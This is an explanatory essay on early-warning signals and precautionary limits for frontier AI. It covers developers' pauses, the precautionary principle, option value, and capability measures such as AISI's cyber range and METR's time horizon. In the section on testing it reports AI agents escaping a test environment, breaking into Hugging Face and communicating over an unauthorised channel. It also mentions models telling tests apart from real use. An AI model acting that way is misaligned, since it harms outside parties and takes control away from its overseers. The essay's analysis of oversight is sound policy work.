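# Early-warning signals and precautionary controls for AI systems

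## What early-warning signals and precautionary controls are

AI developers and governments use early-warning signals to try to notice that an AI system is becoming dangerous before serious harm occurs, and precautionary controls to try to hold it back in time. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted a precautionary control in November 2026. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier of capability, it will not use that model in research meant to make later models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the rule as an experiment.

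This modest rule contains every part of the wider arrangement. An early-warning signal is a measurement or observation that changes before serious harm occurs and leads the observer to judge that harm more likely. Here, the signal is the capability of the newly trained model. The threshold, or trigger, is the level of the signal at which an agreed response is due. A model reaches Anthropic's threshold when it goes beyond existing frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, but the rule doesn't specify how far beyond. The response is the wait, which ends on the fifteenth day regardless of what Anthropic's staff have learned by then. Anthropic decides all of this, including whether to extend the wait, which The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports as a possibility.

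Eight days earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a different way to loosen a limit. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he asked developers to agree on a point beyond which none of them would develop their models until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a concrete milestone. The limit would not loosen just because time had passed, so it could stay in place for years, and somebody would have to judge whether developers had met the milestone. Eli Lifland, who writes for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks contested judgement calls of this sort are close to unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

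Who makes the judgement therefore matters. A hostile blog post, Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, complains that nobody outside Anthropic can check whether the company keeps to its own calendar. Amodei partly concedes the point. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that he considers self-regulation insufficient because a single company that fails to comply could endanger the public.

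The parts form a loop. Someone compares the signal with the threshold, applies the response, then reads the signal again to decide whether to tighten or loosen the response. The response may be an adjustable limit, such as a waiting period or a tier of access, which people can make stricter or looser as evidence changes. It may also be a pause, which is a temporary halt to a named activity, sometimes with a restart condition that developers must show they have met before they resume. Reading, deciding and acting all take time, so the threshold has to be below the level that people believe is dangerous. The gap between the two is the safety buffer. The loop can fail through a false alarm, when people act although there is no danger, or a missed warning, when they don't act although there is.

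### From pretraining to release

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into six stages: collecting data, pretraining, post-training, building the model into a usable system, deployment, and monitoring after deployment. Signals and limits cluster at four points in this process.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and often images or sound, from billions or trillions of examples. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers can already measure one signal at this stage, log-perplexity, which is the average error a model makes in predicting the next piece of text (lower is better). It is available before anyone has adapted the model to particular tasks, but developers cannot tell from it which abilities the model has. Pachocki stresses that it was not at all clear in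 advance that strong skills in cybersecurity and mathematics would appear at the values where they did. The available control is also coarse, since a developer can only delay pretraining or not start it. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to work on security, and Amodei said the company would extend the delay if the work was unsatisfactory.

Post-training then shapes the model for use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for succeeding at tasks, such as reaching the right answer to a mathematical problem or writing code that works. Developers usually alternate between training and testing, so this is a natural point for capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carrying out a cyberattack. The pretraining signal can also be misleading at this stage. OpenAI acknowledges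 that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, drastically raises capability without lowering perplexity. A limit based only on log-perplexity would therefore miss that gain.

Behaviour during testing can also be a signal, though not always an early one. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models equipped to act on computers with little supervision, had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for open AI models. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated over an unauthorised channel and about 700 had joined the intrusion. The incident was a warning about what more capable agents might do, but it had already harmed Hugging Face.

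A company may use a model internally before releasing it to the public. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders know especially little about this stage. The stage matters because the company can use the model to help build the next one. Developers use the term "recursive self-improvement" for the process in which AI models help to build more capable successors, which then speed up the next round. Amodei treats it as a spectrum. At one end is filtering training data with AI-written code, which AI companies have done for years. At the other is a model that builds its successor without human intervention, which he says AI cannot yet do. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies at this internal stage, and so would part of a law Amodei proposes. Lifland quotes that part, which would require companies to assess risks each time they begin training a frontier model or deploying one internally. Many earlier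 rules applied only at the moment of sale.

Developers learn the most about a model after release, because real users do things that testers did not think of. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which tests before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, and they add that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. But some limits can stop working at release. A company can restrict or withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers. If it has published the weights, the numbers that store what the model learned in training, anyone may hold a copy and no one can recall it. The decision just before release is therefore unusually important. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned the launch of a successor to its GPT-6 Astra model after the newer model did worse in safety tests, according to Exame, which cited the Wall Street Journal.

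### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

Signals from pretraining arrive early but reveal little about what is coming, while signals from use are specific but late. How much this matters depends on what kind of knowledge is missing. Writers on technology policy distinguish three conditions that people ordinarily call "risk".

In the strict sense, *risk* means that people know the possible outcomes and their probabilities, as a motor insurer does after decades of keeping accident records. If an accident has probability *p* and would cost *L*, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. By a simple calculation, a precaution that removes the danger is worth buying if it costs less than that. Under *uncertainty*, people can name the outcome but have no sound basis for estimating *p*. Under *ignorance*, they cannot list all the outcomes, so they cannot assign a probability or cost to the missing ones. The first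 signs of damage to the ozone layer were a case of ignorance, because the hazard had been left out of calculations through lack of knowledge rather than carelessness. Nobody had conceived of it.

AI offers clear examples of the last two. Bengio and colleagues report that during 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies knew what the harm was and roughly how it could happen, but not how likely it was. Pachocki plainly admits ignorance in his essay. He expects further "transformative capabilities" when log-perplexity falls to between about 0.68 and 0.70, but says that he does not know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

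Even when someone estimates the probability of disaster from AI, the estimate differs in kind from an insurer's. Amodei objects to picturing AI development as a throw of dice with fixed odds, since the odds depend on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models. He treats this as a reason for optimism, but it also means that an estimate made under today's safeguards is of little use for judging the risk from a company that drops them, or from a model for which they are no longer enough.

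Observers need broad measures and open-ended reports of odd behaviour to catch dangers that nobody has thought of, because an evaluation for a known danger, such as biological weapons knowledge, can detect only that danger. These broader methods may show only that something has changed. The European Environment Agency, an advisory body of the European Union, reached a similar position from the history of environmental and health hazards. Its report *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001) lists twelve lessons. The first is to respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk, and the second is to carry out long-term monitoring and research into early warnings.

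*Prevention* is action against a known harm, and *precaution* is action against a suspected one. Slides on the agency's work, published by the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), illustrate the difference with asbestos. Restricting it in the 1990s was prevention, but restricting it in the 1930s would have been precaution because the evidence was weaker then, even though the fibre was just as dangerous. By this test, the biological safeguards of 2025 were precaution, while a filter that a company builds after criminals have used its model for fraud is prevention. Most controls now proposed for frontier models are precautionary. Their defenders usually justify them by some version of the precautionary principle, a family of rules saying that lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off protection against serious harm.

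### Collingridge's dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston in Birmingham, gave the classic argument against waiting until suspicion has turned into knowledge. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they cannot foresee its effects well enough to know what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

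Bengio and colleagues restate this for AI as an "evidence dilemma". Waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed, while acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. A badly chosen rule can become as hard to remove as the technology it was meant to restrain, so any argument for keeping AI reversible also applies to the controls.

Fast change makes the information problem worse because tests stop distinguishing between systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that AI systems went from a success rate of roughly 20% on one benchmark in 2024 to saturating it fifteen months later, so it could no longer tell a strong system from a stronger one. METR's measure of how long a task a model can complete was close to the same limit. METR could say that Claude Mythos Preview managed "at least" 16 hours, but not much more without new tasks. Evidence about effects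 on society arrives even more slowly.

Similarly, the power problem grows because dependence on AI builds up before the evidence does. Bengio and colleagues count at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems, and companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in the infrastructure behind them. AI also shortens the time available to respond by speeding up its own development. The Straits Times reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. A safety buffer that would last six months at one pace of progress would last only three at double that pace, and a legislature or an outside review board would work no faster than before.

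Collingridge preferred to keep mistakes small and easy to correct, because he did not think better forecasting would resolve the dilemma. He recommended taking small steps, choosing flexible designs and avoiding commitments that are hard to undo, so that people can learn about as fast as the technology changes. Combining early warning with reversible limits is an attempt to do this for AI. Without knowing in advance which harm is coming, its advocates can notice a change, hold the system where it is while they find out what the change means, and lift the limit if the alarm was false.

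This works only if mistakes are survivable and some sign comes before the worst of them. Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, doubts both. He compares AI development to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon, where a driver who can't see the edge should stop, and slowing from 90 km/h to 50 helps little. Amodei replies, in effect, that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, the benefits are large, and he believes developers can make AI safe. Evidence on monitoring won't settle the part of this disagreement that is about values and geopolitics, but a good part is about factual questions, namely how well developers can see danger coming and how quickly they can stop.

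So the case for the arrangement rests on three questions.

- Do the signals come early enough? A signal that appears together with the harm, as at Hugging Face, is of use only for the next occasion.
- Do the limits act in time? Between a reading and a working restriction somebody has to believe the reading, take a decision and make others comply, all within the safety buffer.
- Is the cost of acting on false alarms acceptable? A needless wait of two weeks is cheap. A needless halt of several years could delay medical advances and hand the lead to a less careful developer.

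The historical record on false alarms is suggestive but skewed. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons* neglected cases in which governments regulated as a precaution and the regulation later turned out to be unnecessary, so the agency looked for such cases for the second volume, published in 2013. Most of the cases across the two volumes were still missed warnings. But the agency chose its cases for what they could teach about ignored warnings, so the proportion doesn't show how often alarms about new technologies prove false.

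## The precautionary principle and its critics

The precautionary principle comes from environmental law, where proof that a pollutant is harmful tends to come after the damage is done. Under Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969, the authorities did not have to prove that damage would occur. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, a risk that was not too remote was enough to justify protective measures or a ban.

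The precautionary principle takes its name from the West German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, in which *Vorsorge* means care taken in advance. The federal government made precaution a basic principle of its 1971 environmental programme (Weidner, 1986). The Federal Immissions Control Act followed in March 1974. According to the German environment agency, its purpose is to protect people, nature and property from harmful environmental effects and to prevent such effects from arising (Umweltbundesamt, *Federal Immissions Control Act*).

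German law separates precaution from the older duty to prevent danger. According to *Precautionary principle* (2021), from the environment agency Umweltbundesamt, danger prevention applies when damage is foreseeable with a reasonable degree of probability. Precaution starts earlier, when officials have plausible or serious indications of a risk but are not convinced that it is real. The polluter may then have to refute those indications. The principle lets legislators choose any response from gathering information to prohibiting the activity.

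The United Nations' World Charter for Nature (1982) contains a severe version of the principle, under which activities should not proceed where people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. Governments agreed on a milder version at the Rio de Janeiro conference on environment and development. Under Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration* (1992), where there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage", lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. The rule does not cover harms that are neither serious nor irreversible, and it may not cover expensive remedies. It excludes only scientific uncertainty as a reason for doing nothing, so a government can still cite cost.

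In January 1998, 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a more demanding version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network, which convened them, published it in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It omits the words "serious or irreversible", so any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough to call for precaution. It also puts the burden of proof on the proponent of the activity. The participants thought that ordinary risk assessment gave new products the benefit of the doubt and left victims to prove what had injured them.

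Suppose a developer's tests neither show nor rule out that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen. Under the Rio Declaration, a government may restrict the model, but it still has to argue that the restriction is worth the cost. Under the Wingspread Statement, the developer has to produce the missing evidence.

### The European Commission's tests

The European Union wrote the principle into the Maastricht Treaty of 1992 without defining it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) tried to turn it into a procedure, partly to stop governments from using it to disguise protectionism.

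The procedure separates the decision to act from the choice of measure. Scientists first identify a potentially harmful effect and evaluate it as completely as the data allow. The principle is relevant only if the evaluation leaves the risk uncertain. Whether to act is then a political decision about how much risk a society will accept, and doing nothing can be a legitimate answer. Officials should take account of a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible. If officials do act, their measure has to meet several tests:

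- Proportionality: the measure should fit the chosen level of protection and should not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider less restrictive alternatives, such as tighter controls or provisional limits, although a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.
- Non-discrimination and consistency: officials should treat comparable situations alike, and the measure should resemble those already in force for similar hazards that scientists understand well.
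- Examination of costs and benefits: officials should compare acting with not acting, in the short and the long term. The comparison goes beyond economics, and public health weighs more than economic considerations.
- Review: the measure stays in place while the data are inconclusive and the risk is too high for society to accept. It is provisional, but its end depends on the progress of knowledge and not simply on the passage of time.

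The burden of proof varies from case to case. Makers of medicines, pesticides and food additives already have to show that their products are safe. For other products, authorities may put the burden on the producer in a particular case but cannot make this a general rule, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*.

Anthropic's 14-day wait is strong on proportionality but weak on review, because it ends on a fixed date. Pachocki's milestone-based limit would be better on review, but its unknown length makes it harder to defend as the least restrictive measure available.

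Academic critics, whose objections the OECD collects, say that the Commission set no minimum level of evidence for invoking the principle and ignored cases in which a measure against one risk creates another. They also think the Commission assumed too easily that officials can reverse a precautionary decision when new findings come in, since the technology may remain stigmatized. This last objection matters for adjustable limits on AI, because defenders of such limits promise to loosen them after a false alarm.

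### What four versions would require of an AI developer

Richard Stewart, an American legal scholar, reduced the many formulations to four. The right-hand column applies them to AI.

| Version | Rule | What an AI developer would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Scientific uncertainty does not automatically rule out regulation | Nothing yet, but it could no longer argue that rules must wait for proof |
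| Margin of safety | Keep the activity below the level at which anyone has observed or predicted harm | Stop increasing a model's capability, or access to it, while tests still show no danger |
| Best available technology | Use the best available protection unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk | Apply the strongest available security, misuse filters and monitoring to any model that it cannot show to be safe |
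| Prohibition | Do not proceed unless the proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk | Leave the model untrained, unused or unreleased until it has made the case for safety |

The biological safeguards of 2025 come closest to the best-available-technology version of the precautionary principle. Companies could not rule out the danger, so they released their models with extra protection. A margin of safety is harder to apply to AI. Toxicologists can look for the highest dose with no observed effect and set the permitted dose well below it, but AI developers have no similar curve relating a measurement to harm. Log-perplexity is a candidate for that measurement, but chain-of-thought reasoning makes a model more capable without lowering its log-perplexity.

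A rule that prohibits a frontier model until it is proven safe could work as an indefinite ban, because nobody has yet specified a proof of safety that most experts would accept. Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, rejects versions of the precautionary principle that require technology controls or prohibition, arguing that uncertainty by itself does not justify precaution. He still thinks regulators should consider society's aversion to large harms and the value of obtaining more information before a risky activity goes ahead.

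### When the worst case should decide

Defenders of stronger versions have to explain when the worst case should dominate a decision. Stephen Gardiner's answer, in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), starts from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. As a rule for daily life this is hopeless, because it ignores every possible gain, however large and however likely. Gardiner took from the philosopher John Rawls three conditions under which it becomes reasonable, and added a fourth:

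- The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities.
- They care little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that they cannot accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, which keeps out mere fantasies.

Frontier AI plausibly meets Gardiner's condition about probabilities, but people disagree about whether it meets his conditions about gains and unacceptable outcomes. Häggström, who thinks a driver in fog near a cliff should simply stop, can use Gardiner's argument. Amodei considers the gains important and fears that caution could also lead to an unacceptable outcome, with authoritarian states getting there first. He can therefore accept the argument's logic and still support continuing AI development.

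*There is no core to precaution* (2009) denies that Gardiner's version of the precautionary principle captures what people mean by precaution. It contrasts his single principle with several precautionary practices from navigation and argues that nobody can rank these practices as weaker or stronger. This seems right for AI at least, because a safety buffer, a waiting period and continuous monitoring do different jobs, and a developer with plenty of one may still lack another.

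In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Lara Buchak says she thinks risk-avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than ambiguity-aversion does. Ambiguity-aversion is pessimism in the absence of sharp probabilities, while risk-avoidance gives extra weight to bad outcomes even when the probabilities are known. On her view, there would still be a case for caution if the danger were estimated precisely, and the worst case can get extra weight without being the only outcome that counts.

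In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Rupert Read and colleagues argue that repeating an activity increases the total risk of ruin, a loss so complete that no later gain can make up for it. If each round carries a probability *p* of ruin, the probability of surviving *n* rounds is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 1% per round, that is about 37% after 100 rounds and 5% after 300. A cost-benefit analysis of a single round does not show this accumulated risk, because each round looks like a good bet. Taleb and his co-authors would therefore apply the principle only to harms that are irreversible and can spread across the world, and leave local harms to ordinary risk management. They put genetically modified crops in the first group. Many biologists disagreed, and the dispute was largely over whether a modified crop could plausibly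 lead to global ruin.

The formula also assumes that *p* stays the same. Amodei's objection to picturing AI as a throw of dice applies here, since better safeguards would change the odds. If the risk started at 1% and halved with every generation of models, the chance of surviving all future generations would be about 98%. If the risk grew with capability, the chance of survival would fall faster than if *p* were constant. The argument from ruin therefore depends on the trend in *p*, which nobody can measure directly.

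### Objections and replies

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He thinks that weak versions of the principle are truisms, because no sensible government waits for certainty, and that strong versions forbid everything. Both regulating and not regulating carry risks, so a rule that requires precaution against every possible serious harm rules out every option, including the precaution itself. For example, a ban on nuclear power can lead to more coal use and more deaths from air pollution. He argues that people find the principle useful only because they notice some risks and overlook others.

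In 2021, several European governments cited the precautionary principle when they suspended the AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine, after early reports of rare blood clots in 25 of the 20 million people vaccinated. Governments that kept vaccinating answered that the delay would kill more people than the clots would.

Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, replies that the strong principle allocates the burden of proof by requiring firms to research the risks of their products. Evidence can override this default, so it need not paralyse anyone. But I do not expect this reply to persuade someone who thinks delay is the greater danger, because it does not explain why the developer should carry the burden.

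In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel addresses the contradiction directly. He argues that a usable version of the principle specifies how serious the harm must be, how much evidence there must be, and what precaution follows. The precaution must then be proportional, which requires consistency and efficiency. *Consistency* means that the same version of the principle must not recommend against the precaution. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly precaution that passes this test.

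Under one version of the rule, people should restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible route from it to a global catastrophe. A twenty-year worldwide halt might fail Steel's consistency test, because the same rule would apply to the halt if enforcing it could plausibly lead to a major war. A two-week delay passes because nobody has described a plausible route from it to catastrophe, but passing doesn't show that it would reduce the danger enough. Steel's test removes Sunstein's contradiction, but whoever applies it has to judge which routes are plausible, and most disputes about AI are about that judgment. Sunstein accepts a narrower "anti-catastrophe principle" for potentially catastrophic risks without reliable probabilities, as long as regulators also consider the costs.

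Martin Peterson makes a formal objection in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006). He reads the principle as a rule for ranking acts: if two acts could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes, prefer the one less likely to do so. He proves that no ranking can satisfy this rule together with three conditions he considers reasonable. The first is that preferences must form a complete and consistent order. The second is that nobody should prefer an act that is never better than another and is worse in some circumstances. The third, the "Archimedean" condition, is that if an act's non-fatal prospects get worse, some reduction in its chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for the loss.

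The Archimedean condition and the precautionary rule cannot both be true. Suppose two AI projects carry the same chance of catastrophe, but one would probably cure a disease and the other would probably improve a spell-checker. The Archimedean condition implies that some cut in the spell-checker project's risk would make the two projects equally good. But the precautionary rule implies that any cut would make the spell-checker project strictly better, so no cut could make them equal.

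A defender could drop the Archimedean condition, but would then have to prefer the spell-checker for a one-in-a-trillion reduction in risk. It seems better to drop Peterson's ranking rule instead. Neither Principle 15 nor the Commission's procedure contains it, since both leave room to weigh costs once the threat is serious enough. Carter and Peterson acknowledge that the principle has no standard interpretation as a decision rule, although they find a logical core behind the variants. Peterson has also suggested that precaution may work better as a guide to belief, because wrongly believing that something is dangerous is usually a smaller mistake than wrongly believing that it is safe.

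Critics also object that the precautionary principle has no standard interpretation. The OECD cites a count of at least 19 definitions, and *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle* (Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar, 2023) reports the complaint that current formulations are too vague and ambiguous to guide decisions. Without a minimum standard of evidence, anyone who can imagine a disaster can invoke the principle. Opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, sued in the United States, fearing that it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. The judge dismissed the case because speculative fear did not amount to a credible threat.

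The European Commission anticipated the objection that the principle is too general, arguing that decision-makers and courts define general legal notions over time, as they have with proportionality. An Australian judgment, *Telstra v Hornsby Shire Council* (2006), shows how specific the principle can become. Justice Preston held that it applies only where there is both a threat of serious or irreversible damage and scientific uncertainty about the extent of that damage. The proponent must then show that the threat is negligible, and any precaution must be proportionate. This test is definite enough to use, but it doesn't specify how much evidence makes a threat credible. That depends on how harmful false alarms are compared with missed warnings, a comparison that Kim Kaivanto's model of regulatory error costs formalizes.

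Other critics think the principle gives too little weight to the benefits people lose. The physicist Freeman Dyson called it "deliberately one-sided", because he read it as forbidding any weighing of harms against benefits. The philosopher Max More proposed replacing it with a *proactionary principle*. He treats the freedom to innovate as highly valuable, counts lost opportunities among the harms of a restriction, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the restriction. From 2013, the European Risk Forum, an industry-backed group, promoted a more modest *innovation principle*, under which lawmakers should consider the effect on innovation whenever they plan precautionary legislation.

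Dyson's complaint fits the World Charter for Nature better than it fits Rio or the Commission's tests, which already require some attention to cost. The innovation principle therefore adds little to those tests except emphasis. The proactionary principle does change the outcome, but it shares a weakness with Wingspread. Both decide against the side with the burden of proof when neither side can prove its case, though they place that burden on opposite sides. More's allocation of the burden is reasonable where people can correct their mistakes, but where they cannot, the case for waiting depends on what waiting would achieve.

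### What a delay is worth

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that even a decision-maker who cares only about expected value, and gives no extra weight to the worst case, has a reason to hold back from an irreversible step if better information is coming. The extra value of keeping the choice open is called *option value*.

Suppose that going ahead with a project gains 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100, irreversibly, with probability 0.05. Never going ahead is worth 0. Waiting for one period reduces the gain from 10 to 9. The expected values are:

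- Going ahead now: 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5.
- Waiting, if the wait reveals the truth: 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.55, because the decision-maker drops the project in the bad case.
- Waiting, if the wait reveals nothing: 0.95 × 9 − 0.05 × 100 = 3.55, because the decision-maker goes ahead as blindly as before, only later.

A delay is valuable only for what people learn during it. Here, waiting nearly doubles the project's value if it reveals the truth and lowers it by 0.95 if it doesn't. If the probability of learning the truth is *q*, the value of waiting is 3.55 + 5*q*, which exceeds the 4.5 from going ahead immediately once *q* is above 0.19. A one-in-five chance of learning the truth is therefore enough to justify this particular delay.

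Real tests miss some dangerous projects and flag some safe ones. Suppose a test during the wait catches 80% of dangerous projects, and the decision-maker abandons any project it flags. If the test also flags 10% of safe projects, waiting is worth about 6.7, still well above the 4.5 from going ahead at once. If it flags 40% of them, waiting is worth only about 4.1. Too many false alarms can therefore cancel the benefit of waiting, even if the test misses few dangerous projects.

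The case for waiting depends largely on irreversibility. If the developer could go ahead, notice the danger and stop after losing only 2, going ahead would be worth 9.4 and there would be no reason to wait. If waiting would reveal whether going ahead leads to disaster, it is the better choice whenever the probability of disaster is above about 1%. Two people who put that probability at 2% and 50% should therefore agree on the delay, provided they agree on the payoffs and on what the delay would reveal.

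That last condition is hard to meet for AI. Anthropic's 14 days have option value only if its staff run tests whose results could change what they do next. Waiting may also fail to reveal some information, since developers learn much about a model from real use. In that case, developers could learn more from a limited release than from a longer delay, if the harm it risks is small enough to reverse. Competition also increases what is lost by waiting, although in this example a wait that revealed the truth would be worthwhile even if it used up half of the gain.

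### Applying the principle to AI

The European Parliament applied the principle to this field early. Its February 2017 resolution on robotics included a code of conduct under which researchers would follow the principle, anticipate effects on safety and take proportionate precautions. Calls for a halt often put the burden of proof on the developer, as Stewart's prohibition does, without using the name. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter arguing that developers should build powerful AI systems only once they are confident that the effects will be positive and the risks manageable. The institute's October 2025 statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely.

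The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank in Washington, rejects this approach. AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) traces the European Union's AI Act to the principle and argues that the Act's method, which sorts applications by anticipated risk and sets requirements to match, does not suit generative models such as ChatGPT and Claude. AEI says regulators developed this method for older "big data" systems, whereas generative models come from a different computing paradigm. It therefore prefers case-based rules for specific applications to general rules for the technology. It also repeats broader criticisms that the principle can distort priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation.

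AEI has a point about classification, because a general-purpose model has no single use. But rules for specific applications take effect only when there is an application. They might not cover a model that a company uses internally to build its successor, or agents that escape from a test environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. AEI published its paper almost two years before that incident.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, published *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. In it, Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin argue that restrictions based on speculative harms slow the adoption of AI and deprive people of its benefits. They prefer their own version of the innovation principle. They think most innovations do good and pose modest, reversible risks, so governments should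 clear the way for them and add guardrails where necessary.

The option-value calculation supports Castro and McLaughlin where risks are reversible, as they assume. A company can withdraw a faulty hiring tool and compensate the applicants, so there is little reason to delay the tool until every doubt is gone. The assumption is much less secure for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, or for published weights that nobody can recall. ITIF published its report before companies had to decide whether to release such models.

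## Warning signs in measurements of capability

During a delay before release, developers learn about a new model mostly by measuring what it can do. Some measurements test for a particular danger. Others track general ability, or how fast AI is helping to build its successors, and people have to infer the danger from the results.

### How a capability evaluation works

Evaluators start from a harm and break it into the steps needed to cause it. To attack a company's network, for example, an intruder has to map the machines, steal a password, move from one machine to the next and take over the server that holds the data. Evaluators can't let a model attack a real company, so they build proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that require the same skills.

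Testers then try to get the best performance they can out of the model, a process called *elicitation*. They give it the tools an attacker would have, let it make several attempts, and let it write at length as it works. If they put too little effort into this, a more patient attacker may get more out of the model than they did. Finally, they compare the score with a threshold they chose beforehand.

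A *rule-out* test measures an ability that any model would need to be dangerous in a particular way, so a model that fails it despite good elicitation is probably not dangerous in that way. A multiple-choice exam on virology is one example. A high score on it is only weak evidence of danger, because passing an exam is much easier than making a virus. A *rule-in* test has to be realistic enough that success is strong evidence of danger. In one design, evaluators check whether novices with the model's help can complete laboratory work that novices without it cannot.

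Capable models pass the cheap rule-out tests, and rule-in tests are slow and expensive, so a developer can easily have a model that has passed every rule-out test but has not yet been given a rule-in test. The companies that added biological safeguards in 2025 were in roughly this position.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built something close to a rule-in test for cyberattacks. In the test, a model tries to take over a simulated corporate network, which requires completing 32 steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports results for models given a budget of 10 million tokens each (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%,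 and the best single run completed 22 steps. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Counting steps gave about two months' warning here, whereas a pass-fail test would have scored every model before Mythos Preview at zero. But AISI's network had no active defenders, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that models can successfully attack weakly defended networks, but not whether they can do the same to well-defended ones.

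Ten attempts is also a small sample. A model with a 26% chance of success per attempt would still fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so ten failures don't rule out a success rate of one in four. An attacker who can make thousands of attempts can succeed even if the rate is far lower.

### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known measure doesn't depend on choosing a danger in advance. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, runs the model on the same tasks, and fits a curve in which success becomes less likely as tasks get longer:

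*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply the chance of success falls as *t* increases. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half.

METR previously estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled every year. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon in the revised data has recently grown about tenfold a year. The post predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

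This measure can no longer distinguish between the strongest models. To locate *h*, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails as well as tasks that it usually completes, and it has few tasks longer than 16 hours. Without enough longer tasks, the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve. For example, a model that completes 90% of eight-hour tasks has a horizon of 72 hours if *b* is 1, but 24 hours if *b* is 2. METR needs longer tasks to find out which estimate is right, and people have to spend days or weeks on each one to establish how long it takes.

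METR has also introduced an "expenditure horizon", which compares the cost of using agents with the cost of employing people. According to The Decoder, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 came out too late to be included in METR's paper, so even its results were soon out of date.

### Log-perplexity

Tests become saturated because each has a top score. In his November 2026 essay for OpenAI, Pachocki proposes tracking pretraining instead. He points out that GPT-4 largely saturated the tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3, while researchers have continued to measure prediction error.

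The standard formula for log-perplexity is:

*L* = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

*N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power *L*. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a log-perplexity of 0.

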